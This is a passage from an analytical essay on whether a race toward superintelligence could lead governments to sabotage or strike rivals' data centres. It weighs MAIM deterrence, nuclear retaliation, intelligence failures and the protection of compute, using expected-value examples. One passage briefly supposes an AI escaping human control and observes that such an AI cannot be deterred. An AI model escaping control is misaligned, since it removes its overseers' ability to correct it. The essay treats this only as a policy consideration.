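| What the government believes | Value of waiting | Value of attacking if no nuclear war follows | Attack pays if the chance of nuclear war is below |
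|---|---|---|---|
| As above | −40 | −26 | 19 per cent |
| Domination is 90 per cent likely, and an attack cuts this to 36 | −72 | −39 | 54 per cent |
| Domination is 10 per cent likely, and an attack cuts this to 4 | −8 | −13 | It never pays |
| Coming second would cost only 20 | −10 | −14 | It never pays |
| An attack cuts the chance of domination only from 50 to 40 per cent | −40 | −42 | It never pays |

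A government that is nearly sure of losing everything could rationally accept a better than even chance of nuclear war, though Brodie would probably have doubted that any real government would. In the last three rows, the attack is a bad idea even with no risk of nuclear war. The argument over whether AI will lead to preventive war is mostly about which of these beliefs governments will hold.

Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates how likely some of them are. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, takes the case in which the United States is ahead and breaks MAIM into three claims:

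- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
- In that case, China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
- The United States will then back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as described. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance of the more dangerous outcome, in which China acts and the United States refuses to back down. The 42 per cent chance that China acts covers everything from cyberattacks to nuclear strikes. Delaney thinks the milder actions are much more likely, so the chance of a missile attack must be well below 42 per cent.

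A six-month delay is also a hard standard to meet. If a country's compute doubles every year, the recovery calculation implies that destroying 90 per cent of it a year before the country reached its goal would set the country back by about six months. A few acts of sabotage would probably cause a much shorter delay, unless they also held up the supply of new chips.

### What nuclear weapons would still protect

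Domination would be much less likely, or less complete, if the country that came second kept a working nuclear deterrent. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, made this case in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. They argue that as long as a country can retaliate, even a technologically superior rival cannot force it to give up what it cares about most. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited power over Russia on questions that Russian leaders consider vital.

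To remove that protection, the AI leader would have to destroy all the other side's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to use them, or build a nearly perfect missile defence. Submarines make the first option especially hard, because missing even one could be disastrous for the attacker. Seawater blocks radar, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines as decoys.

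Winter-Levy allowed that there might be temporary windows of vulnerability. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic, but the United States did not attack. Lalwani added that very fast progress in AI could change the calculation, probably because rivals would have no time for countermeasures.

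The political scientist James Fearon reaches a similar conclusion in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people. Fearon doubts that AGI could make a disarming first strike reliable, partly because nobody could test such an attack beforehand. Suppose a country has 300 separate weapons and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying all 300 is about 5 per cent. If the chance for each weapon is 99.9 per cent, the chance of destroying them all rises to 74 per cent, but the attacker could not know whether its chance per weapon was 99 or 99.9 per cent.

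Fearon uses North Korea to show what a small arsenal can do. Its economy is tiny and its population is about 7 per cent of that of the United States and 2 per cent of China's, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. He expects that if missile defences became excellent, threatened countries would find other ways to deliver their weapons, such as smuggling them in.

Nuclear weapons therefore discourage a preventive attack on data centres in two ways. The target's weapons make the attack more likely to end in disaster, and the attacker's own weapons make falling behind less dangerous. If Winter-Levy, Lalwani and Fearon are right, a nuclear-armed government that comes second is closer to the row where it loses 20 than to the row where it loses 80.

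Their argument applies less well to the fear that an AI will escape human control. A country can threaten to retaliate against another government, but nobody knows how it would deter such an AI, so this fear might justify an attack even if the attacker's submarines were perfectly safe. But a government that took the fear seriously would have the same reason to stop its own most advanced projects, so an agreement to slow down would suit it better than a war. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack American projects, it would probably also be willing to limit its own.

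Leaders may not accept the experts' reassurance. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same collection, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI will matter more than what it can actually do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) supports him. It describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised an American president. In the scenario, American intelligence reported that China was spending $200 billion to reach AGI within a year, and then a leading American company claimed to have reached it. Participants who believed in a lasting first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Beliefs about that advantage also affected how seriously participants considered options that could make a crisis with China less stable. An exercise carries no real risk of war, so participants may have been bolder than an actual government would be.

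### Knowing when to attack

A preventive attack also depends on a judgement about how far the rival has got. After the Soviet atomic test in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles from it on paper filters, but some senior American officials still refused to believe the result, according to a Modern War Institute essay on superintelligence and nuclear deterrence. No one has an equivalent way to detect superintelligence. The essay also cites the launch of Sputnik and the cheap, capable models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, both of which surprised American observers.

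Even fairly good intelligence might not be enough. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that a rival is close to superintelligence. A government's analysts raise the alarm in 90 per cent of the years when this is true and in 10 per cent of those when it is false. The chance that an alarm is correct is then

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 32 per cent.

If a rival that close has a 50 per cent chance of achieving domination, then after an alarm the chance that the rival will achieve it is only about 16 per cent. With the values used earlier, waiting is worth about −13 and attacking −15 at best, so the government should wait. It would need better analysts or several independent signs before attacking made sense.

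But uncertainty can also lead to an early attack. A government that cannot see inside a rival's AI companies might overestimate them, as American analysts did with Soviet bombers and missiles, and attack a project that was years from success. It might also choose to attack early because chip factories are a much better target before the rival has installed the chips it needs.

Mazarr doubts that there will be a single moment when an attack would be worthwhile. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, with further delays before discoveries turn into weapons or wealth. Delaney points out that a leading country could expand its projects so gradually that no step would be alarming enough to justify war. But governments sometimes act on slow changes. In 1914 some German generals favoured war because they expected Russian rearmament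 to leave Germany much worse off by about 1917.

Delaney also offers two replies on behalf of MAIM. The first is that a vague threat can still deter. No one has defined exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country will shoot it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would ever fire. The second is that a country could reveal its limits through its actions, starting with minor sabotage and leaving time to negotiate. This would help if the other side knew who was responsible and recognised the sabotage as a warning, but sabotage that looked like an accident wouldn't serve as a warning.

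### Attribution and escalation

A large missile attack on American data centres could not be anonymous, since radar and satellites would show where the missiles came from. Mueller thinks the threat of nuclear and conventional retaliation probably already deters attacks on that scale. He is more concerned about cyberattacks and sabotage, whose source may be hard to prove. An attacker who expects to remain hidden has less reason to fear retaliation, although an operation small enough to hide will usually do less damage.

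On the earlier numbers, the smaller attack may be more tempting. Suppose an open attack on data centres carries a 25 per cent chance of nuclear war. Its value is then −44.5, worse than the −40 for waiting. A secret operation reduces the chance of domination only from 50 to 45 per cent, but it carries a direct loss of only 2 and a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war. Its value is about −38.6, slightly better than waiting. A government could therefore reject a missile attack as reckless and still approve sabotage.

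It might then approve another operation, since the first would have achieved so little. If each of twenty operations carried an independent 1 per cent chance of nuclear war, the combined chance would be 18 per cent, close to what a single open attack might carry.

If the rival retaliates only by damaging the attacker's own AI projects, an attacker that is losing the race may accept the exchange because it has less to lose. Mueller therefore thinks the rival would need to threaten a heavier punishment, but that threat is less believable when the original attack was small. The United States could announce exactly which actions it would retaliate for, but an opponent might then do everything just short of them.

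An attacker could also misjudge how serious its attack would look. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so a strike meant only to slow a research project might look like the start of a larger war. But he thinks an attack on American data centres would seem less extraordinary if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. Iran likewise attacked data centres in the Gulf after war had already begun. An attack on large AI sites may well be most likely during a war that started for some other reason.

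China may also have little interest in starting one over AI. Mueller suggests that its leaders might let American companies develop AGI first, then copy it and use it more effectively. Spying would serve that plan better than sabotage. According to Mazarr, most reports say that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect a sudden, decisive defeat.

The leading country might also have a motive for preventive attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI could tempt states into war to secure its advantages for themselves as well as to deny them to a rival. A country that reached AGI first might attack the second-placed country's compute to stay ahead. It would be stronger than its rival, as the United States was when its officials studied a strike on the small Soviet force in 1961, but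 in both cases a few surviving weapons could destroy the attacker's cities.

### Should data centres be easy to attack?

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the preventive motive could keep the peace, since governments that expect sabotage have less reason to seek dominance. On this view, data centres' vulnerability is useful, because a threat to disable a project works only if rivals can reach it. The proposal, MAIM, takes its name from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each side could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. They present it as an addition to nuclear deterrence, not a replacement. They also propose that states agree on the steps of escalation in advance and build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

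RAND gave nearly the opposite advice in the 1950s, when it wanted potential targets to be able to survive an attack. Mazarr says that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of Cold War deterrence, which rested on each side's ability to retaliate. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also notes that MAIM relies on preventive sabotage, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation.

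During the Cold War, submarines and silos protected each side's weapons, but the cities were left exposed. Each side could destroy the other's cities, which made both careful. Data centres under MAIM are in some ways like those cities, except that the other side has a reason to attack them. Destroying Moscow would not have made the United States any safer, but destroying a rival's compute could gain a lagging country valuable time.

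Mazarr adds that a country that reached superintelligence before anyone struck might be able to prevent a strike. Each side would then have reason to hurry, and to act on weak evidence that the other was hurrying. He and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to the proposal's critics that states would probably threaten dangerous projects whether or not anyone recommended it. They hope the right measures could turn this impulse into stable deterrence. The prediction that states would make such threats is MAIM's strongest point, because strategists' advice against acting on the motive would not remove it. It supports clear communication and keeping data centres away from cities, but it does not show that governments should leave data centres easy to destroy.

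Other RAND writers prefer protection. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry and want to make American AI more resilient, so that the country can survive whatever course the race takes. Mazarr's alternative combines protection with promises not to attack the other side's AI projects, better intelligence, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. Protection is appealing partly because it can reduce what a rival gains by attacking. If an attack would cut the chance of domination only from 50 to 40 per cent, a fearful rival should not attack even if it could be sure of avoiding nuclear war.

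Protection could also make the rival more fearful, because the rival would know that it could not stop the project later. The most dangerous time might then be while the shelters or spare sites were still being built. Mueller recognises that a country cannot make its data centres as safe as possible to deter attack and also leave them exposed to reassure its rivals. Leaving them exposed on purpose would be difficult in the United States anyway, since many private companies own the sites and some sites duplicate others.

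Protection still seems the better choice, especially cheap measures such as backup copies and spare transformers, which do not threaten anyone. Exposed data centres would reassure a rival only if it was confident it could recognise a bid for dominance in time. They would also be vulnerable to every other attacker, including terrorists and countries fighting a war over something else.

Mueller also suggests an even cheaper measure, which is to stop exaggerating what AGI would do for whoever gets it first. A rival that constantly hears about permanent dominance will expect domination to be more likely and more harmful, and these two beliefs do the most to make an attack attractive. He concedes that the government has limited influence over such claims, because companies attract investment by making them.

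### Where the old argument would apply

Wohlstetter's argument would apply in full to compute if a country's ability to retaliate depended on a few data centres. Making the decision to retaliate and passing it on was one of his six obstacles, and even missiles that are safe from attack are useless if nobody can order their launch. Suppose a government relied on AI at two sites, with no backup, to interpret warnings and transmit orders. If an attacker had a 90 per cent chance of disabling both, the critical risk would be 0.28, the same as for bombers at those odds, compared with 0.95 for ordinary data centres. If both countries relied on AI in this way, each would also have to worry that the other might strike first out of fear.

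No public evidence suggests that any nuclear power is close to this. According to the Modern War Institute essay, the American nuclear command network has more than 250 separate systems. Both the United States and China have promised to keep nuclear decisions under human control. Fearon recommends isolating nuclear command systems even more strictly from outside networks and giving forces printed codes that do not depend on computers. Keeping these systems out of commercial data centres would also be wise, because an attacker might destroy part of one without knowing it was there.

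A government worried about losing its command network might make retaliation automatic. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system for launching a counter-attack if its leaders are cut off. North Korea said in 2022 that its nuclear forces would strike automatically if an attack endangered their command system. Automatic retaliation restores the threat of a counter-attack, but a fire or power failure at a site the network depends on might then be mistaken for the start of a war.

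The argument would also apply if AI systems became a major weapon and could run only on a few large clusters. In a hypothetical case, two countries' main way of hurting each other, short of nuclear war, is AI that carries out cyberattacks or directs swarms of drones. If being struck first means a loss of 30 and striking first a loss of only 6, the critical risk is 6/30, or 0.20, the same as for unprotected bombers. The smaller stakes do not change the ratio, but they might make leaders more willing to gamble. A country could not retaliate with copies of the weights alone, because the models need chips to run on. But retaliation might need only a small share of the chips, so a modest reserve at protected sites could restore a second-strike capability.

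The game-theory model of the race in Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, gives some support to this concern. In the model's simplest version, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but sabotage is the better choice for each whatever the other does. Adding AI-made "wonder weapons" and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable. Shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control, could create room for cooperation. As with Ellsberg's formula, the results depend on the values assigned to each outcome.

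Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally are a third case. Fearon observes that before 1945 a country's safety depended on its size or on a powerful ally, and this is still true of these countries. An attacker has much less to fear from them, so F is higher whatever he attacks. If such a country's drones or cyber weapons also depended on a few data centres, destroying these would disarm it, and Wohlstetter's argument would hold almost unchanged. If not, the attacker would still need another motive, but a preventive one could be enough.

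Past attacks on nuclear programmes suggest how much the threat of nuclear retaliation matters. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the three targets had nuclear weapons or an ally prepared to use them on its behalf. American officials also considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, but decided against it.

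Large AI clusters in countries like the UAE, which has no nuclear weapons and no formal American promise of nuclear protection, fall partly into this group. A rival of the United States might think it much safer to attack an American company's data centre there than one in Texas. With the earlier values and a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war, attacking would still be worse than waiting if it reduced the chance of American domination only from 50 to 45 per cent, as it might while most American compute is at home. If enough compute moved abroad that the same attack could cut the chance to 20 per cent, F would be about −30, well above the −40 for waiting.
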